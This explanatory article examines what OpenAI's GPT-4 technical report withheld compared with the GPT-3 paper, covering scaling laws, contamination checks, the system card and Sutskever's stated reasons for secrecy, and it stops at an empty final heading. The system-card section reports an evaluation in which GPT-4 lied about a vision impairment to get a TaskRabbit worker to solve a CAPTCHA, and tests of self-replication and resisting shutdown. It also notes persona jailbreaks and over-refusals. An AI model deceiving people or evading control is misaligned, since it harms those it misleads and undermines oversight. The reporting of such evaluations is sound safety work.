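# The GPT-4 technical report and the withholding of model details since 2023

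## What model reports disclosed before 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a 98-page technical report on its language model GPT-4. Developers publish technical reports themselves to describe their models, usually without peer review. The GPT-4 report gave test scores and discussed risks at length, but left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Researchers had come to expect most of these details from developers of large models, and OpenAI had supplied nearly all of them for GPT-3 three years earlier. Other large developers have since published reports with similar gaps.

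### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, describes the training task as predicting the next word, given all the previous words. The training software compares each prediction with the word that came next, then slightly adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the right word more likely. A model's size is its number of parameters. Its architecture determines how the parameters are connected, including the number of layers and the width of each. GPT-2 and its successors use an architecture called the transformer. Some transformers, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters on a given piece of text.

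Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The data mixture is the list of sources, such as web pages, books and code, with the share of each. Training runs on many specialised chips at once, and training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they perform.

After this process, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore add a second phase, called post-training. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's post-training in its launch post. Trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model to score replies, then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot favor replies with higher scores.

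To rebuild a model, another laboratory needs its architecture and size. It needs the token count and data mixture to tell whether a better score came from a better design or from more and cleaner text, and to check for contamination, meaning test questions in the training data. Compute figures let it compare models trained with the same amount of compute, and the hardware details help it judge whether it could afford to train one itself. Post-training details matter because two chatbots built on the same base model can behave quite differently.

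A knowledgeable reader can infer a great deal about a model from its parameter count, training tokens and compute, and these are presumably the figures a competitor would most like to have. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow. According to the formula they fitted, known as a scaling law, doubling the parameters multiplies the error by about 0.95, provided data and compute are not in short supply. The shape of the network mattered much less. At a fixed parameter count, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

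### The GPT-3 paper as a yardstick

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind. The paper touches on every item that the GPT-4 report later withheld, so it is a fair point of comparison for later reports.

Brown and colleagues listed eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest has 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, and can take in 2,048 tokens at a time. They reported using GPT-2's design with one change, a sparser pattern of connections in alternate layers. Readers can check the largest model's size with an earlier formula from Kaplan and colleagues for standard transformers, 12 × layers × width², which gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters.

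On data, they trained every model on 300 billion tokens from five sources:

| Source | Share of training | Times seen in training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

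The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They are not proportional to the sizes of the sources because the team chose to repeat text it thought was better, so the model went through Wikipedia more than three times and saw less than half of the web crawl. An appendix describes how the team reduced 45 terabytes of compressed crawl to 570 gigabytes. The team trained a simple classifier to tell curated text from raw web pages, kept mostly the pages that scored well, and then removed near-duplicates.

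Brown and colleagues also disclosed a mistake in their attempt to limit contamination. They had searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in the tests, intending to delete the matches, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they left out several tests that overlapped almost completely with the training data, and rescored the rest using only questions with no detected overlap. Most scores barely changed, but the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 82.3% to 79.3%. They concluded that contamination had little effect overall, and published the overlap for each test so that readers could check.

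The GPT-3 paper also gives the settings of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the schedule by which the adjustments grow and then shrink, and the number of tokens processed per step, up to 3.2 million for the largest model. The version of GPT-3 in the paper was trained only to predict text, so there was no post-training to report.

Brown and colleagues disclosed the least about hardware. They named the chip, Nvidia's V100, and said that Microsoft had provided the cluster, but gave neither the number of chips nor the length of the training run. They described Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based books corpora", so outsiders could not identify the collections that made up about 16% of the training mix. OpenAI did not publish the assembled dataset either. A well-funded laboratory could have used the paper to build something close to GPT-3, though not an exact copy.

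### Estimating training compute

The paper's compute table rests on a rule of thumb that outsiders still use to estimate what developers do not publish. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, another four. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

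Multiplying 6 by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues reported 3.14 × 10^23 because they used the more exact count, 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would take about ten years to do this much computation.

The rule omits the compute used by attention, one of the transformer's operations, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10% of the total for the models they compared. It also assumes that every parameter is active for every token. Their table corrects for this with a column for the active fraction, which is 1 for GPT-3 and one half for T5, an earlier Google model built in two parts. A mixture-of-experts model needs the same correction, because using its full parameter count overestimates the compute.

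OpenAI's competitor Google was still publishing these numbers in April 2022, for a larger model called PaLM. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* gave the size as 540 billion parameters, the design as a dense transformer (all parameters active), and the hardware as several "pods" of Google's own TPU v4 chips. Synced (2022), a technology news site, reported from the paper that the training data was 780 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, source code and social media conversations. The rule gives 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the same figure, roughly eight times GPT-3's. Google disclosed much less about PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, a year later.

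The rule relates training compute, parameter count and number of training tokens, so any two of them give the third. A developer that wants to keep one secret must also withhold at least one of the others. Readers can also use the rule to find errors. The table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 2.65 × 10^22 FLOP for an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters trained on 850 billion tokens, which is less than its entry for a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. The rule gives 2.65 × 10^23, so the exponent must be a misprint.

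When a report omits a number, outsiders have to estimate it or obtain it privately. For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, researchers needed to know how much compute was used to train each model they tested. They could work this out directly for some models. For GPT-2, they first had to estimate the token count, at 28 billion, by comparing its training text with GPT-3's. They got the figures for Gopher and Chinchilla, two models from Google's DeepMind, through private correspondence.

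Chinchilla is also the best example of what the field gained from published figures. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should train a very large model on a modest amount of text, and OpenAI designed GPT-3 accordingly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) instead recommended a smaller model trained on more text. It predicted that the compute spent on Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the training text. The researchers then trained that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher.

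The resulting guideline is about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. For GPT-3's compute, the guideline gives roughly 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the ratio, with the caveat that it is best only for minimising error on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

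The developers of GPT-3 and Gopher had published each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so readers could tell that both models had been trained on too little text for their size. It also helps to know how a developer counted parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, while the Chinchilla team counted all parameters.

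### Model cards and system cards

Models also came with documents other than research papers. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. They worried that people found the systematic errors of commercial systems only after the systems were in use. Face recognition, for example, failed more often on darker-skinned women. A model card would state who made the model, what it should and should not be used for, and how well it performs for different groups of people. The paper included example cards for a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

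Model cards asked for little about how a model was made. The card has a place for the model's type and training data, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote that companies need not "reveal proprietary training techniques", and that details of the training data might be impossible to provide. A developer can fill in such a card honestly without giving the model's size, compute or data mixture. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a model is, asks for a separate data card on the dataset's contents and preparation, partly so that others can reproduce the work. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-3 in addition to the paper.

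A system card applies the same idea to a whole deployed product, including the filters and rules around the model. It focuses on risks, how the developer tested for them and what it did about them. Meta used the name in 2022 for an account of how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI included a system card in its GPT-4 report.

### Withholding before GPT-4

Publishing a method and releasing a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, are separate decisions. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with open weights, possibly without knowing how the developer made it. A published method lets others make their own version if they have the money. OpenAI withheld weights before it began withholding the method.

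The withholding started with GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI stated the model's size (1.5 billion parameters) and described its training data, 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It said it was concerned about misuse, such as fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also quoted its charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

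OpenAI then gave GPT-2 a staged release, putting out larger versions step by step and watching for harm in between. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of the process. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February 2019, the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. Having found little evidence of misuse, it released the full model, including the weights, in November.

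By then others had rebuilt GPT-2. A student in Munich replicated it but decided, after talking with researchers, not to publish the result. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer an option, since OpenAI had already described the model and released a smaller version. They meant this as an argument for releasing the rest, but it equally supports not describing the next model if the aim is to stop others from building one.

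Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered access to a hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI published GPT-3's method but did not release its weights. Instead, from June 2020, customers could send text to the model and get text back over the internet through an interface known as an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this: sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could run so large a model anyway, and it could cut off customers who misused the service. OpenAI had not cited money as a reason in the case of GPT-2. It still released the weights of some later models. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) pointed to CLIP, which matches images with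 text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without a paper. The launch post outlined the post-training and referred readers to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, for the method. OpenAI said only that the underlying model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022 and had run on Microsoft's Azure computers. The post gave no parameter count, token count, compute figure or data mixture.

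## What the GPT-4 report said and what it withheld

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The model takes text and images as input and produces text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) consists of a paper of nearly 40 pages, including appendices, on the model's abilities and a system card of about 60 pages on its risks. OpenAI also published a shorter launch post on its website.

### The refusal

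In a two-paragraph section near the start of the paper, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving "no further details" about the model's architecture and size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, and "training method, or similar". The words "or similar" let OpenAI withhold related facts that it did not name, such as the length of the training run.

"Further" refers to three facts OpenAI had just given. GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model that OpenAI first trained to predict the next token. The training data included public data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method based on ranked replies that it had used for ChatGPT.

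Nothing in this description distinguishes GPT-4 from other chatbots of the time, except perhaps the licensed data. For GPT-3, OpenAI had listed the number of layers, their width, the number of training tokens and the share of each data source. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) gives parameter counts for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it gives only the same three facts about how OpenAI made GPT-4. The rule of thumb for training compute can't be used to estimate the missing figures, because OpenAI withheld all three quantities in it.

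OpenAI cited papers on several techniques it might have used in GPT-4, but did not say which it had used, if any. In one sentence of the report's introduction, it cited 34 earlier works as examples of recent interest and progress in the field. They include two papers on mixtures of experts, several on more efficient ways to compute attention, and one on tuning a large model by experimenting on small ones.

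On the title page, OpenAI names no individual authors and asks readers to cite the work as "OpenAI (2023)". The online listing has OpenAI first, followed by 279 other authors. Several pages of credits near the end list staff by team and job. According to these credits, Nick Ryder led the work on architecture and data, Qiming Yuan led the sourcing and processing of the dataset, and separate teams worked on images and on long inputs. The credits do not describe the architecture or the dataset.

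### Training facts elsewhere in the launch documents

OpenAI disclosed somewhat more than this, but scattered it across the appendices, the launch post and the system card. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that training finished in August 2022, seven months before the release. In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had rebuilt its training software over two years, designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's Azure division, and trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of the new system. The table lists these and other disclosures alongside the items that OpenAI withheld.

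| Item | What the launch documents contain |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer; accepts images; versions that take in 8,192 or 32,768 tokens at a time |
| Size | Nothing |
| Hardware | A supercomputer designed with Azure; no chip type or number of chips |
| Training compute | No absolute figure; only the compute of smaller models as a fraction of GPT-4's |
| Dataset construction | Public, licensed and "created" data; mostly English; nearly all from before the end of September 2021; some filtering; questions from two mathematics benchmarks |
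| Training method | Next-token prediction, then imitation of sample replies, then reinforcement learning |

As a safety measure, OpenAI used classifiers and word lists to find documents that probably contained inappropriate erotic text, and removed them before training. It also removed personal information "where feasible". It did not report how much text either step removed.

OpenAI disclosed the most about post-training, especially where it affected safety. The basic steps were the same as for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate sample replies, then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to make its replies score higher on a reward model built from human trainers' rankings.

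The model still gave harmful advice in some cases where the trainers' instructions had been vague, and it also refused some harmless requests. To correct this, OpenAI had GPT-4 itself grade replies against a written rubric, sorting each into a category such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for answering prompts known to be safe.

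OpenAI described a similar procedure for reducing invented facts when the model works from a supplied text, for example when summarising an article. GPT-4 answers a question, lists any invented facts in its answer, rewrites the answer without them, and checks the new version. If the check finds none, OpenAI keeps the original and rewritten answers as a comparison for training the reward model. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

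Another developer could try these procedures from the description alone, but would not know how much they contributed, because OpenAI did not say how many sample replies, rankings or training steps it used.

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

The paper's most technical passage on training describes what OpenAI called predictable scaling. Developers of small models can try many settings and keep the best, but a run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat. OpenAI therefore built training software and optimisation methods that behave the same way at small and large scale, so it could forecast the results of the large run from small ones.

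It began with the model's loss, or prediction error, and assumed that the loss at the end of training follows this scaling law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because no model can predict text perfectly.

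OpenAI found the constants by training smaller models with the same method, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitting the formula to their losses. It then extended the curve to GPT-4's compute to predict the final loss. It made this prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any of the run's partial results. It measured loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was close to the predicted value.

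Extrapolating over a factor of 10,000 is a demanding test, and the result is strong evidence that OpenAI had its training process under control. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the code is private and OpenAI did not identify the smaller models. The report also omits the fitted constants and the size of the prediction error.

A loss figure does not tell anyone what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to predict a test score. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model must write short Python functions. The pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI found that the pass rate approximately follows another power law:

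−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C^(−k)

E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm of a pass rate is zero when the model always succeeds and grows more negative as it fails more often, so the minus sign makes the left side a positive measure of failure. A value of 0.69 corresponds to a typical pass rate of 50%, and 0.1 to about 90%. As compute grows, the right side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate rises.

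This time OpenAI used models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets based on how well smaller models did. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before the run. The paper has a chart for the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that predictions for the other buckets were almost as good, except for the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. It did not explain the miss or give its size.

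The method works only for problems that even the small models can sometimes solve, because a model that never solves a problem has a measured pass rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore restricted the formula to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It suspected that the same law holds for the rest of HumanEval but could not show it. The formula gives no forecast for tasks that small models cannot do at all, which are the tasks on which a larger model is most likely to surprise its developer.

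OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had tended to do worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Why the charts do not reveal GPT-4's compute

The loss and HumanEval charts both plot performance against training compute, which OpenAI had declined to disclose. OpenAI kept the figure secret by expressing compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total. GPT-4 is at 1 on the horizontal axis, and a model trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute is at 0.0001.

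A little algebra shows why readers cannot recover the absolute number. Let G be GPT-4's compute in FLOP and let x be a model's position on the axis, so that C = Gx. Substituting this into the scaling law gives:

L = a(Gx)^b + c = (aG^b)x^b + c

A reader can estimate b and c from the shape of the curve, then subtract c from the curve's height at x = 1 to get the product aG^b. But the reader can't determine a and G separately, because for any value of G, some value of a produces exactly the same curve.

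Suppose, for illustration, that b is −0.1 and aG^b is 1. Then a is about 251 if GPT-4 took 10^24 FLOP and about 398 if it took 10^26 FLOP, but the two charts would be identical. The same is true of the HumanEval formula, with αG^(−k) in place of aG^b.

If a reader knew the absolute compute of any smaller model on the chart, they could find G, GPT-4's compute, by dividing that figure by the model's position on the compute axis. But OpenAI labelled these points only as smaller models. Taking a from an earlier scaling law would not work either, because its value depends on the text used to measure the loss, and OpenAI measured the loss on its own code.

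### Test results

Much of the rest of the paper covers exams written for people and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. On a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. OpenAI placed this around the 90th percentile of test takers and GPT-3.5's score of 213 around the 10th. Outsiders later recalculated GPT-4's percentile.

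Other results were much weaker. GPT-4 had a rating below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. It scored 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, which American students take in secondary school.

The benchmark results include OpenAI's estimates of contamination:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Test questions found in training data |
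|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 86.4% | 70.0% | about 0.6% |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 95.3% | 85.5% | not checked |
| ARC | Grade-school science | 96.3% | 85.2% | about 3.4% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what pronouns refer to | 87.5% | 81.6% | about 0.9% |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 67.0% | 48.1% | 25% |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 80.9 | 64.1 | about 21% |
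| GSM-8K | Grade-school mathematics | 92.0% | 57.1% | about 1% |

GPT-4 beat every earlier language model on all seven benchmarks. It also beat systems that other developers had built or tuned for a particular benchmark, except on DROP, where the best such system scored 88.4. On HumanEval it won narrowly, scoring 67.0% against 65.8% for a system that combined GPT-3.5 with a method for testing its own code.

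OpenAI documented its exam procedure in detail. An appendix gives example prompts, the dates of the GPT-4 versions tested, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's replies are. It also records errors, including a bug that cut answers short on two mathematics exams. OpenAI fixed the bug and reran both exams. The report gives no comparable detail on the main training run. It omits the optimiser's settings and the number of tokens per training step, both of which the GPT-3 paper had included.

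GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice questions before post-training with human feedback and 74.0% afterwards, so its knowledge came almost entirely from pre-training. Post-training also made the model's confidence less reliable. Before it, the probability that GPT-4 assigned to an answer was usually close to the chance that the answer was right, but afterwards the match was much poorer.

### What OpenAI disclosed about contamination

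To check whether exam questions appeared in the training data, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the questions and the data. It then picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searched the training data for them. If any string appeared, it counted the question as contaminated. It scored each exam with and without the contaminated questions and reported the lower score.

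The search found none of the bar exam's questions but 39% of those on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. GPT-4 did better on the remaining LSAT questions, and counting only those would have raised its score from 163 to 169. OpenAI could not make this correction for a few exams. The search flagged both essay questions on the GRE, a graduate school admission test, and 92% of the questions on the Advanced Placement English Literature exam, and OpenAI reported those scores unadjusted.

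Removing contaminated questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the exam results. This is reasonable evidence against simple memorisation of the matched questions, but OpenAI acknowledged that its search could miss slightly reworded ones. It did not check the post-training data because it considered that dataset far smaller and unlikely to contain any given question.

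OpenAI ran a similar search for the benchmarks, usually on a random sample of 1,000 questions. Excluding the quarter of HumanEval problems that matched lowered GPT-4's score from 67.0% to 65.58%. OpenAI did not search for HellaSwag questions because it had used a version of the test with private questions.

OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for testing language models, had accidentally entered the training data. It did not specify which portions or how they got there. It left BIG-bench out of the results, as it had with the most contaminated tests for GPT-3.

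GSM-8K comes with practice questions for training and separate questions for testing. OpenAI deliberately added some of the practice questions to the first phase of GPT-4's training to improve its mathematical reasoning, along with some from MATH, a harder benchmark. These questions made up a tiny fraction of the training data. OpenAI advised readers to treat GPT-4's 92.0% score on GSM-8K as somewhere between that of a general model and that of one tuned for the test. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also uneven because the results table mentions a prompt to reason step by step only for GPT-4.

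Readers can't check any of these percentages, because repeating the search would require the training data, and OpenAI published neither the data nor a list of its sources.

### The system card

The system card covers twelve kinds of risk, including false statements, hateful or biased text, help with weapons, loss of privacy, effects on jobs, and users trusting the model too much. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. It engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law and education. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, which had few safeguards, to the version it released. For example, when a tester asked for websites selling unlicensed guns, the early version named some and the released version refused.

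Testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, and no less accurate. But many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, and longer ones contained more mistakes. The testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

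The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could without human help earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. In one exercise GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

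ARC found earlier versions of GPT-4 ineffective at the overall task, but it had not been able to fine-tune them. The released model could handle longer inputs and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

The card also covers the launch's effect on competition between developers. OpenAI asked forecasters what would reduce the pressure to race, and they suggested waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait longer. According to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Microsoft confirmed at the launch that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since the previous month, so the public was using the model before the card appeared.

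OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, GPT-4 produced it 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Users could still get around the safeguards, for example by instructing the model to adopt a hateful persona. OpenAI wrote that the system card was not comprehensive, that it had hand-picked the examples, and that most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The card did not cover image input, one of the model's main new features. OpenAI has also edited the card since the launch. A later copy discusses DALL-E 3, an image generator released months after GPT-4.

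*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, describes the GPT-4 report as a precedent for presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and limitations together. That fairly describes how OpenAI documented the model's behaviour, but not how it documented the model's development.

### Two commitments

Directly after the refusal, OpenAI wrote that it was committed to independent auditing of its technologies. It planned to share further technical details with "additional third parties who can advise us" on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name these parties, set a date or specify what they would receive. It also did not commit to following their advice or publishing it.

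In the other commitment, which closes the section on scaling, OpenAI planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped other developers would do the same. This was stricter than its practice with GPT-4, when it predicted the loss shortly after training started and registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended. OpenAI gave safety as the reason, since a developer that knows roughly what a model will be able to do can plan precautions before the model exists. It did not say where it would register the predictions or whether outsiders could see them.

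## The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI gave its two reasons, competition and safety, in a single clause of the GPT-4 report. It did not rank them or explain how withholding details such as the parameter count would improve safety. Most of the explanation came from interviews over the next six weeks with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time.

### Competition first, safety later

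An hour after the announcement, Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that he could not comment on how much bigger GPT-4 was or why it was better. The only reason he gives in *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT* (2023) is that "it's pretty competitive out there".

He said more to James Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, which The Verge published on March 15, 2023. He called both reasons "self evident". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety, he said, was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change because it would eventually be easy to do great harm with such models.

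Sutskever gave Fortune a similar answer. He said the secrecy was mainly to stop commercial rivals from quickly replicating GPT-4, and that safety would become a reason to limit information about how OpenAI made its models once they were more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*).

At a Stanford seminar in April, the interviewer asked Sutskever whether safety or the need for money had driven OpenAI to close its models. He replied that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the reason (Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023)). He said the field was in "the competitive phase" and that safety would become the reason later.

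Sutskever's ranking is believable, partly because he put competition first in all four conversations even though safety is the more flattering motive. By his account, safety explains little of what OpenAI withheld in March 2023. Someone who had read only the report would not have guessed this, because it gives both reasons without ranking them.

Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. Its founders had announced in 2015 that they would "freely collaborate" with others. "We were wrong," Sutskever said. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is going to be extremely powerful, it makes no sense to open-source it, and predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

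### A question about details, an answer about weights

Vincent had asked about sharing research, but Sutskever's answer was about open-sourcing, which usually means releasing a model so that others can run it. The risks differ because someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it at once, while someone who only reads a description of the model still has to pay to train one.

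At Stanford, the interviewer passed on requests from researchers for the model without its safeguards, the trained parameters, and specifications detailing how OpenAI had trained it. Sutskever replied that "model access" could be a fruitful compromise and mentioned OpenAI's access programme for academics, but he did not address the specifications. When a student asked what GPT-3 and GPT-4 had cost to develop, he said he couldn't comment "for obvious reasons".

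He did concede to Vincent that there was "merit" in the idea that open models help people develop safeguards. If more people studied the models, he said, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good". OpenAI again responded by giving selected institutions access. This lets researchers study how a model behaves, but not how OpenAI made it.

Sutskever applied the safety argument to information about how OpenAI made its models only in the Fortune interview, and there he was talking about the future. His example at Stanford was an AI that could set up and run a biological research laboratory by itself. The risk from such a system is a good reason to keep its weights private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of layers in GPT-4.

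### What each detail was worth, and to whom

Suppose OpenAI had published a fuller report and two people read it: an engineer at a rival company with a large computing cluster, and someone with an ordinary budget who wants to do harm.

From the parameter count, the rival could have learned what size of model was enough to reach GPT-4's scores and roughly what it cost to run. That would have saved some trial runs, although a good laboratory could already choose a sensible size from published scaling laws. The rival also knew that GPT-4 was larger and trained on more data, because Jakub Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn that both seemed to be part of why it was more accurate. Knowing whether a model has 200 billion parameters or two trillion does not help a would-be attacker write malware or get round a refusal.

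A rival that knew GPT-4's training compute and the type and number of chips could have estimated a budget, planned its own cluster, and told investors what matching GPT-4 would take. The compute figure would also have put an absolute scale on the charts in OpenAI's report, so rivals could have compared their own progress on HumanEval with OpenAI's at the same compute. An attacker would mainly have learned that they could not afford to train such a model. Sutskever said at Stanford that universities could no longer compete at the cutting edge because of the cost.

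Details of the architecture would probably have been more useful to a rival. A rival that knew which of the techniques cited in the report had worked at GPT-4's scale could have skipped expensive experiments on the others. An attacker without the weights could do little with a description of the network, though it might help a skilled one choose a similar public model to rehearse attacks on.

Details of the training data would help a rival, which could copy the data mixture, adopt the filters and approach the same publishers for licences. A rival could not copy all of the data, though. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that OpenAI had used feedback from ChatGPT users to tune GPT-4, and no rival had a chatbot with as many users. Disclosure could also enable a narrow kind of harm, because someone who knew exactly which websites OpenAI collected text from could plant misleading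 material there before the next collection. A short table of broad sources like the one in the GPT-3 paper would hardly help with that. Publishing the dataset itself would be riskier, since it could expose personal information, but OpenAI had published GPT-3's table without the dataset.

The settings for next-token prediction are useful mostly to someone about to pay for a very large training run. Post-training costs far less, so someone with a small budget might gain something by applying OpenAI's method to a smaller model with public weights, such as Meta's LLaMA, which had leaked online a few weeks before.

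OpenAI described post-training more fully than any other part of GPT-4's training, including how it taught the model to refuse requests. Those details would be useful to someone trying to get around the refusals. OpenAI may have had a good safety reason for publishing them, since other developers could copy the technique. But if it had decided what to withhold based on what helps attackers, it probably would not have described the refusal training and hidden the parameter count. Its choices make much more sense if it was withholding what would help competitors.

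The safety argument is stronger when the reader has bad intentions and a great deal of hardware, as a hostile government might, or is a rival company that means no harm but is careless. If details help more companies build a model like GPT-4 sooner, one of them is more likely to leak it or skimp on testing, and all of them are under more pressure to hurry. OpenAI discussed this pressure in the system card as "acceleration risk", the risk that racing would lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner.

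This is the best safety argument for withholding even mundane figures, but Sutskever did not make it in the interviews. OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4 weakens the argument somewhat. OpenAI predicted in the system card that GPT-4's main international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. If that was right, the launch probably did more to speed up rivals than publishing the model's layer widths would have.

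### The copyright explanation

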